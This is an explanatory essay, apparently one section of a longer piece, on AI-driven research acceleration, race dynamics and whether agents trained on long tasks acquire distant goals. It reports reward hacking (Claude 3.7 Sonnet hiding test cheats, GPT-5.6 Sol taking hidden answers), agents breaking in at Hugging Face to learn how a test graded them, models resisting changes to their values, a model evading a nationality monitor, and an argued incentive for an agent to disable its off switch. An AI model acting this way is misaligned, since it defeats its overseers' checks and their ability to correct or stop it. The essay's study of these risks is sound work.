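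Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex program to check whether their software had caused the failures. Most of the same failures appeared. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, largely on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the one it chose.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model on this work, and newer models have come out since. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they say so openly. The team published the reviews so that others can disagree. A larger test with better models might well turn out differently, but the models would have to show better judgment, since the engineering already worked.

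A single conversation might have rescued either project. A supervisor who checked after the first day would have found that one agent had run out of ideas with more than four days left, and could have told it to try again with better data. That would have taken perhaps an hour, though nobody tested whether it would have worked.

### Twice the speed with people in charge

The best outside evidence on a real laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it and had access to staff and confidential data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index built from benchmarks. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively put AI's share of the present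 acceleration at about 80%.

The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI does best. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

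Other measures give much bigger numbers. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures have different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the number shrinks from 45 to 12 to 1.9 as the measure gets closer to a laboratory's goal of better models.

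Amdahl's law explains some of the shrinkage. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. The employees may also misjudge their own productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. The amount of code is no better a guide, although Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that it still implies a large gain. Starting from an earlier figure of eight times as much code, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

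For step 2, whether people or AI directed the research matters more than how much it accelerated. METR found that people were mostly using AI as a research assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. So a laboratory may have doubled its pace without a program that runs its own research. But METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and it saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

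Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The policy doesn't require the AI to work alone, which seems right, because research can speed up a great deal before anyone automates all of it.

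### A proof in mathematics

Largely automated projects can also produce results outside AI research, for example in mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses in his newsletter a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that a group called Physical Superintelligence published on its blog. The conjecture is roughly that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, then at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it. If that is true, quantum computers can't vastly outdo ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about unstructured data, except on a small share of inputs.

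Clark says that mostly automated researchers do such work and that people then have to understand the results. One success is weak evidence of how often such a system fails, since nobody has to publish the failures. Here the machine did most of the work before people examined it. That order is reasonable in mathematics because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it.

This weakens the argument that research needs autonomy. In mathematics and programming, steps are quick and consulting a person would slow them down badly, but software can often check the results, so a person need not step in until the end. In biology, results may be hard to interpret, but experiments are so slow that consulting someone adds little delay. The difficult cases are those where experiments are quick and only an expert can interpret them. Much AI research is like this, including both projects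 that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

### Two ways to organise the same programme

Suppose a laboratory wants to halve the cost of training its models and expects the research to take months.

A research program could use a chain of tasks. People decide which questions to pursue and divide them into pieces, such as reproducing a known result or testing twenty versions of a method. Each piece goes to an agent with a budget and a stopping point, much like one of Drexler's services. Somebody grades each piece on its own, so the agent gains nothing if a later piece goes well.

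Or it could give a single long-running agent the whole goal and a supply of computing power. The agent would choose the questions, keep notes, start other agents to help, drop ideas that failed, and report back when it had results.

Existing systems are much closer to the chain than to the long-running agent. OpenAI's intern takes well-defined tasks from people, and Anthropic's AL4 means one task under supervision. OpenAI wants to build something closer to the long-running agent. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, looks forward to "a whole research lab in a data center" and to systems that can work indefinitely. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues ran came closer to this than most, but people chose the agents' questions and the agents had only six days.

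The speed of each arrangement depends on how often someone checks and how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose the programme has 60 consecutive tasks that each take an agent eight hours. If nobody checks, the agent finishes in 20 days. If a researcher has to approve every task, the agent completes one per working day and needs 12 weeks. If she checks after every five tasks, the agent can start a new batch each Monday, Wednesday and Friday morning and finish in four weeks.

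Now suppose each task carries some chance of a wrong turn that the agent doesn't notice, which spoils everything until the next check. The researcher always catches it, and the agent then repeats the work since the last check. The average times are:

| Chance of a wrong turn per task | Check every task | Check every five tasks | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 62 weeks |
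| 1% | 12.1 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 0.1% | 12.0 weeks | 4.0 weeks | 3.0 weeks |

Checking every task is slow in every row, as Branwen would expect. But checking only at the end is much slower when the agent is unreliable, and is fastest only when the chance of a wrong turn is below about 0.6%. A real agent would notice some of its mistakes, and a mistake wouldn't always spoil the rest of the work. Even so, the two agents on Opus 4.8 both took a wrong turn on the first day.

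### What would a laboratory in a hurry choose?

AI companies openly compete on research speed. In the share-offering documents that Rai describes, Anthropic tells investors that its internal use of Claude is "further strengthening our leadership position". CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, says that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. At that stage the company is its own customer, so no outside buyer can insist on supervision.

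For now, this competition seems to favour the chain, with fewer checks as the agents improve. A laboratory that let today's agents work unsupervised for months would probably lose to one whose researchers checked their work three times a week. According to gentic.news, Anthropic thinks that in the likely future, people still set the direction and a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Each person would then be responsible for the work of a hundred or more, so the checks would have to be brief.

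Skipping checks becomes more advantageous if agents become much more reliable, and even more so if they also become faster. Agents ten times as fast would finish the 60 tasks in two days without checks, but would need three and a half days with the same twelve checks, because the researcher still stops work at five. Over a year, a rival that never waited for her could get well ahead.

But a laboratory could remove her and keep the chain. If software could grade each batch as well as she does, the next batch could start at once, and the chain would run as fast as the long-running agent. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers identified many of the real faults in two papers, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the same reviewers would have recognised a good one. Competition on speed therefore gives laboratories a stronger reason to remove people than to give one agent a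 months-long agenda.

The long-running agent would need some other advantage, and the most plausible one is memory. A researcher who has spent three months on a problem knows many things she never wrote down, such as why she abandoned an idea that looks promising again. When the work is split into a chain of separate tasks, each task starts with only the notes from earlier ones. If much useful knowledge were lost this way, laboratories would have a good commercial reason to keep one agent on the problem throughout. Today's agents don't have this advantage, because they lose track of their own instructions within a week.

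If laboratories build such an agent, it will be the clearest case of step 4 so far. It would choose today's experiment to help make a discovery months away, and computing power it saved in March would be useful in June. The Opus 4.8 agents, whose goal ended with the paper, finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

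## Whether systems trained on long tasks acquire distant goals

A laboratory could deliberately give an agent a research goal that takes months. Step 4 could also come true by accident, if training a system to finish long tasks gives it goals that extend beyond those tasks, much as Carlsmith thinks planning might appear as a by-product. Companies would then end up with far-sighted systems even if Barak and Edelman are right that far-sighted planning brings little advantage.

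### Wanting, as seen from outside

Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that a system can hardly be good at long tasks without wanting something. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that their lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

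By "want" he means only that a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so a system that finishes them has to return to its target after each surprise.

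If a task presents 40 obstacles and an agent has a 2% chance of abandoning the task at each one, it finishes 45% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it finishes 96% of the time. Training that rewards finished tasks will therefore favour agents that persist, and their advantage grows as the tasks get longer.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some evidence for the link. The researchers designed simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability, then compared agents' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a benchmark that involves fixing bugs in real software. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results. The findings are preliminary, and better models tend to be better at most tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability is why agents do well on SWE-bench.

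Soares adds that the target may differ from the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and admiration from friends, and they invented birth control. An AI might likewise acquire a mix of aims that happened to accompany good results in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, it would try to get around them as it would any other obstacle.

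### How long does the wanting last?

The 40-obstacle calculation shows an advantage for an agent that stays on target until the task is finished, but not for one that still cares afterwards. Soares's own example is a chess program, which "wants" in his sense because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays, and this wanting ends when the game does.

Paul Christiano made a related objection in the discussion of the essay. If a model proposes good ways to get whatever someone asks for, people can change what it "wants" by changing the request. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't change or test for. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of "want". A defender replied that wanting comes in degrees, and that whether people will be able to see and control an AI's wants is a separate question.

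Soares argued elsewhere that nobody can separate the plan from the planner in a complicated world. Ten experiments with three possible results each can turn out in 59,049 ways, too many to plan for in advance. But another reader pointed out that someone could ask the system for just the next step each time. He imagined a person who reviews each hour of an AI's work and rates how useful it looks for an objective six months away. The AI might then learn to want actions that the reviewer would rate highly, without caring what happens in six months.

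One sceptic tried to turn the dispute into a forecast. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If AI could do this, he was 85% confident that a system about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Another reader replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about how "tool-like" such a system would be, and that nobody knew how to measure this.

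A later review of the essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but lists ways to avoid disaster. An AI might also want to act with integrity, and that might outweigh its other wants when they conflict, as it can in people. Developers might build the AI so that its pursuit of a goal stops short of betraying them, or people might decide not to build such systems. The review calls Soares's point obvious, and the modest version, that long tasks reward persistence, nearly is. But something else would have to make the goal last beyond the end of the task.

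### How cheating could lengthen the goal

Christiano's *Mechanism 1*, a reply to Barak and Edelman, describes one way this might happen. A business that wants an AI to write good code can judge the code without running it, after the AI has explained its decisions, or it can run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, so competition pushes businesses towards it.

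But rewarding good results in the first hour also rewards code that hides faults, tampers with logs or fakes user reports. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. Developers do have such problems. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly, and that users complained it hid these cheats in other files.

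A business might discover the tampering weeks later, label those cases as bad behaviour and train on them. The AI could then learn not to tamper, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that the business would later catch. The second lesson would give it a reason to care about what happens weeks after the task. If the business responds by checking after a year, it may extend the AI's goal to a year. This could happen without anyone wanting a far-sighted system, and without the AI being especially good at long-range planning.

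Christiano illustrates the selection with a population in which 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. Suppose the short-term systems tamper whenever it pays, and each round of late checks catches and removes 60% of them. The far-sighted systems tamper only when they expect to get away with it, so each round removes 2% of them. The result depends heavily on whether the population also contains honest systems, which the checks never remove:

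| Rounds of late checks | Far-sighted share with no honest systems | Far-sighted share if 20% were honest at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% |

By the fifth round in the last column, honest systems make up nearly all the rest. These numbers are only an illustration, because training adjusts a model rather than selecting from a population. But they show that the argument is vulnerable, since late checks select for far-sighted cheating only to the extent that honesty is hard for training to find. The checks can't distinguish far-sighted cheating from honesty.

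A critic in the discussion thought businesses would notice the danger because tampering would hurt them, just as a dishonest employee would. Christiano agreed that it would probably hurt them somewhat, but he worried about how they would respond, because a company can usually find a quick way to train away a problem that is common enough to affect profits. Another reader compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription makes sense but resistance still builds up.

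Barak preferred to divide the work among AIs. One would write the code, another would look for bugs, and each would pursue a simple measure that people understand, such as how fast a website loads. Christiano agreed that companies would do this but doubted that it would be enough. He compared it to people who know nothing about software overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, when the engineers care only about looking good today. He could accept a 75% chance that the problem never becomes serious, but thought 99% would be hard to defend.

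### A goal that training can't see

Christiano's other mechanism is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a goal it already has. Suppose an AI has somehow picked up a long-term goal, such as making a certain company rich. If the AI scores badly, training will alter the goal, and the AI will stop pursuing the original one. This gives it a reason to score well whatever the goal is, so very many long-term goals lead to good scores. The only short-term goals that do are those close to "score well". Training based only on scores can't distinguish between systems with these different goals.

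Christiano estimated a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes. He called the idea speculative.

Barak and Edelman's side also found it plausible but raised several doubts. If the part of a system that represents its goal is separate from the part that pursues it, developers might be able to penalise long-term goals directly, though Christiano asked what such a penalty would look like. A system with a long-term goal must also work out, during each task, both that doing well would serve that goal and how to do well. A system that simply wants to do the task can learn both over thousands of earlier tasks, so it should score a little better and training should favour it.

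They also thought deceptive alignment would refute their essay only if it happened extremely consistently, since otherwise people with trustworthy AI could keep the other systems in check. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help a lot but said people might still be unable to tell which systems to trust. The way companies now use AI further weakens the essay's argument, because tens of thousands of agents can be copies of one model and would all share any hidden goal it had.

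Christiano explains why training might preserve a distant goal but not where the goal comes from, which is the biggest gap in his argument. A system that cares only about the present task gains nothing by protecting its future self from retraining, so it can't become far-sighted this way. The goal has to come from somewhere else, such as late checks on tampering, the text the model learned from, or chance.

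There is some evidence that models will protect values they already have. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which language models, including Claude 3 Opus, sometimes tried, without being prompted, to prevent changes to their values. Deceptive alignment requires this behaviour, but protecting a value such as harmlessness is very different from pursuing a goal a year away.

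### Would a model wait for its money?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. From many such choices, they estimated the sum at each delay that was equivalent to $1,000 now for that model.

They then compared exponential discounting, the kind that reinforcement learning uses, with hyperbolic discounting. Under the hyperbolic kind, money n months away counts for this fraction of its value:

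1 / (1 + kn)

where k sets how impatient the chooser is. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely and the exponential one fitted badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size.

Mazeika and colleagues consider this highly significant because hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to the far future than exponential discounting does. For example, if both halve the value of money due in 12 months, money due in 60 months keeps 3% of its value under exponential discounting and 17% under hyperbolic discounting.

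But hyperbolic discounters are bad at keeping to long plans, because their preferences change as the rewards get closer. With the same curve (k = 1/12), $1,000 in 48 months is worth $200 now and $1,500 in 60 months is worth $250, so the discounter plans to wait for the $1,500. After 48 months, the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,500 is worth only $750, so the discounter takes the $1,000. People discount in a similar way, so a simpler explanation for the result is that the models learned from human writing and answer questions about money as humans do.

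The models weren't going to receive any money, so their answers are stated preferences. A model that says it would wait five years for $10,000 may never give up anything during a real task for the sake of a later one. Mazeika and colleagues also left models out of the main analysis if their answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

They also had models compare ordinary outcomes with outcomes in which the model's own preferences would later be reversed, a test more directly relevant to deceptive alignment. Larger models were more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed. The researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. It does suggest that a large model might already have the motive to protect a distant goal if one appeared.

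### Thirty quarters at a trading desk

Researchers study goal drift by observing what models do over a long run. Arike and colleagues had models manage a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Shares that served one goal worked against the other. The models then received news articles and emails that pressured them to change course but never ordered them to.

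The drift score measures how much the share of the budget that a model invests as instructed falls under pressure. If a model invests 80% as instructed without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was cutting emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling a model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

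Another version tested whether a means can become an end, which would be a natural way to acquire a distant goal. The models had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. After 16 quarters of making money, GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back properly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters its only error was a slight failure to sell the old ones.

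The drift doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4o mini had acquired the goal of making money. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the moneymaking phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's own replies with nonsense, drift rose with the amount of nonsense. The models therefore seem to have been copying their earlier behavior, whatever it was. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

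Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor lapses. But when newer models took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted, and could see its record, several of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting in all the trading experiments.

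In one test, models pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched goals when it could reason at length before acting, so its persistence in the standard version fits copying its earlier actions better than attachment to profit.

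These experiments cover seven and a half simulated years but don't require foresight. The right decision each quarter was to buy the same kind of shares, so a model that cared only about the current quarter could score perfectly. The experiments show that newer models can keep to an instruction for a long time, which is part of what Soares predicted. As Arike and colleagues acknowledge, they don't test for goals that the model acquired in training. Menon and colleagues point out that resistance to drift isn't purely good, because a deceptive agent would need it too.

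### Rewarding each step by itself

If rewards at the end of long tasks can produce distant goals, developers might avoid them by not passing those rewards back to earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a form of myopic training that does this. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards towards the value of each action, so the system gains by setting them up. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", values the action at step i at

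rᵢ + aᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward at that step and aᵢ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which it had to get past its own tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its scores were high and its programs were bad. With MONA its scores were lower and its programs were better.
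- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and it escaped the monitor. With MONA, nationality made no difference.
- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Under ordinary training it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could collect the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one box and stopped.

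In the camera example, whether the agent cheats depends on whether it is trained to look ahead. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. If pushing in one box honestly takes 10 steps, it earns 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 25 steps, it earns 1.75, so training on the total reward favors cheating. When the agent is trained step by step, blocking the camera brings no benefit, because the second box's reward comes later and the overseer doesn't approve of the blocking.

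How much performance MONA loses depends on whether the measured reward was the right one. In the programming test, it lost only points that were undeserved. In the loan test, it lost accuracy that depended on a forbidden shortcut. The loss would be serious where a strategy is excellent but impossible for people to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA system would have had great difficulty learning that move, because nobody would have approved it. Farquhar's team considers MONA probably unnecessary for current systems and doesn't recommend it for them.

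This drawback would matter more to a research laboratory than to most businesses, because a laboratory is looking for ideas that its staff wouldn't have thought of. These experiments don't show how large the drawback would be, because the language models took only two steps per task and the longer task was a toy problem.

The protection is also easy to lose. In one variation, the overseer judged a summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The model learned to hint at nationality again. So approval has to rest on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to add information about actual outcomes. MONA also only removes an incentive to learn far-sighted behaviour during training, so a model that had already learned distant goals from text could keep them.

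### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most alarming thing agents are known to have done on their own initiative. METR investigated and found that the hundreds of agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI's test was grading them.

That is a near goal, because it concerned the test they were taking and would have become worthless when the test ended. The agents had the same test to pass, so they could cooperate without sharing any longer-term aim, even though their number makes the episode look like a conspiracy. They were also bad at hiding what they had done. An agent that wanted to be free to act next month would have had a strong reason to avoid attention, though it might have lacked the skill.

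The cheating that METR caught in GPT-5.6 Sol looks similar. The model took hidden answers to its current task, and nothing about this suggests that it was preparing for another one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hidden cheats are slightly more ambiguous, because hiding something helps only if someone looks later. But that is usually the user, checking the finished work a few minutes afterwards.

All of this is stubborn pursuit of a near goal, as Soares would predict. It is still dangerous, both because it hurts outsiders and because it can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent might have from Monday to Friday to finish a task that it would complete 90% of the time if nobody stopped it. If there is a 30% chance that its operators will shut it down first, its chance of success is 63%. Disabling the off switch on Monday would raise that to 90%. The agent would have a reason to do this even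 if it cared about nothing beyond Friday, and longer tasks leave more time for such a step to help.

An agent that cares only about this week is easier to control in one respect, because it has no reason to behave well now in the hope of a better opportunity next year. Its misconduct should appear early and often, while the stakes are fairly low. If one task in 100,000 leads to a break-in, a company that runs a million tasks a year will see about ten break-ins a year. A system with a distant goal might cause none and still be more dangerous, because it could be waiting for a better opportunity.

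### What would count as evidence?

To show that an agent has a distant goal, an experiment would have to make its present task conflict with a later outcome. The agent would have to give up some of its score, without being asked, for a benefit that arrives after the task ends. Working unsupervised for a long time isn't enough to show this, and neither is cheating to improve the current score.

For example, researchers could give an agent a budget for a task and let it quietly store some of the money where a later agent, running on the same model, would find it. In half the runs, the agent would learn that a later agent will run in six months. In the other half, it would learn that the company is retiring the model. Some agents in both groups would store money by mistake, so the researchers would compare the two rates. If agents stored money in 6% of 500 runs of the first kind and 1% of 500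 runs of the second, the gap would be more than four times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even then, the model might be imitating stories about scheming computers. The evidence for distant goals would be stronger if the behaviour persisted across many different wordings of the task and the model kept working toward the same later outcome in unrelated tasks. Christiano made a similar point when he distinguished wants that change with the prompt from wants that don't. The study in which models resisted changes to their values comes closest to such a test, because a model's values matter mainly for what it will do later.

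A negative result would be harder to interpret. If deceptive alignment is possible, a far-sighted model that suspected a test would use the whole budget on the task and store nothing. Researchers would then need evidence from inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple predictors on models' internal activity. For the largest models, these predicted preferences almost as well as a method based on the models' answers. Researchers could use the same technique to look for preferences about what happens after a task. But the predictors also learned from the models' answers, so they might miss a preference that a model never reveals.

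## Whether restraint survives competition

Suppose a company finds signs of a distant goal in its best model and decides not to release the model. If its rivals release similar models, the company loses sales and systems with distant goals spread anyway. This is the usual argument that one cautious actor can't restrain the rest, and the dispute over step 5 is largely about whether the argument is right.

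### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

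In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model covers any precaution that slows a team down, including limits on autonomy if they have that effect.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, both teams know this, and e = 1. B can win by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below A's. If A chooses 0.8, B can choose just under 0.5 and win with almost a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. B prefers this to losing, which gives it a payoff of 0 even if A succeeds. To be sure of winning, A has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where B could win only by making disaster certain. A then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, A could choose 0.6, because losing would be less bad for B, and the chance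 of disaster would be 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

If A refuses to compete on these terms and takes every precaution, B wins with a safety level just under 0.7 when e = 1. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%, but A gets nothing for its restraint.

This result depends on B fearing a disaster as much as A does. If B thinks precautions are pointless, it takes none, and if A is then fully cautious, B wins and disaster is certain. So the case against restraint is much stronger when rivals are careless than when they are merely ambitious.

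Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone's capability is fixed. If the teams know nothing about any capability, including their own, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cut costs ε/n, where n is the number of teams, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and now runs a greater risk when it does. The two balance at

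s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. The formulas for this and two other cases give the following risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams always adds to the risk, and having more teams usually does too. Adding teams doesn't increase the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

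Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that an uninformed team lacks. Today's AI companies are probably nearer the last column, since public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead.

The teams also lose from the race. Two fully hostile teams that know everything each have an expected payoff of about 0.29 under the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model. Each would expect 0.5 if both could commit to full safety.

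Writers disagree about whether real actors face the same trap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats a catastrophe as something that hits both sides whoever wins, so the risk of it doesn't affect their decisions and the fear of being beaten drives them instead. If the chance of disaster is 10% whichever company finishes first, a company that drops out still faces that 10%, so the danger gives it no reason to drop out. But if racing raises the chance to 30%, the extra 20 points are a reason not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race, so it isn't in a racer's own interest.

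### How much can one company achieve by slowing down?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this for three AI companies. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of becoming the market leader, but a catastrophe caused by any of the three would ruin them all.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies each use half their computing power for capability research. They go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule bound all three and served their joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

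If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of the one the common rule achieves. Most of it happens because one of three sources of danger has almost disappeared. Even if the rivals hadn't reacted, the chance would have fallen to about 61%.

These figures describe a scenario and are not predictions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore assumes intense competition and can't show that it exists. Gan's result is still useful because it separates two claims that people often confuse. One company's restraint may be far less effective than a common rule and still do some good.

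### Who does the selecting?

Competition might also favour autonomous agents even if nobody decides to race. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, as AI systems do. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to produce agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones.

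*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on this argument, uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, for traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the system intends. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI that helps people build smarter successors that humans understand less well.

One objection is that people do the selecting. Killing sheep may help a wolf raise more young, but it won't help a sheepdog do so, because the farmer decides which dogs breed. Developers likewise decide which models to build on, and customers decide which to buy.

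The strength of this objection depends on how well buyers can tell which agents have the unwanted trait. Suppose agents with the trait start with 1% of the market and, because they are cheap, the ratio of these agents to all others grows by half each year. After ten years they have 37% of the market. If buyers can recognise the trait and scrap 40% of these agents every year, the ratio instead shrinks by a tenth each year, and after ten years the agents have about 0.35% of the market.

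Buyers may also want some of the traits that Hendrycks fears. A company will scrap an agent that steals from it, but it may pay extra for one that replaces its staff. In the second case, buyers are selecting for a trait he fears, so their choices don't count against his argument.

Developers also can't select as they please if they are under pressure themselves. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams pay for safety, while careless teams avoid that cost and also move faster. If a project takes 100 steps and carelessness makes a team 25% faster, the careless team finishes when the careful team has done 80 steps. The careful team may then have no market left in which to use its judgment.

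Selection supports step 3 more than step 4. Autonomy can save a buyer money directly, but a distant goal is worth nothing to a buyer unless it improves the work. Selection would therefore favour a distant goal mainly if it came with something buyers wanted and they couldn't detect the goal.

### Promises that competition weakened

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles A's position in the race model, where a team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The change is strong evidence that competition erodes promises, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful company and explicitly made pausing depend on its lead.

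The European Union's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 is weaker evidence. The rules have not been repealed, and they mostly cover sensitive uses such as hiring, not how far ahead a system plans.

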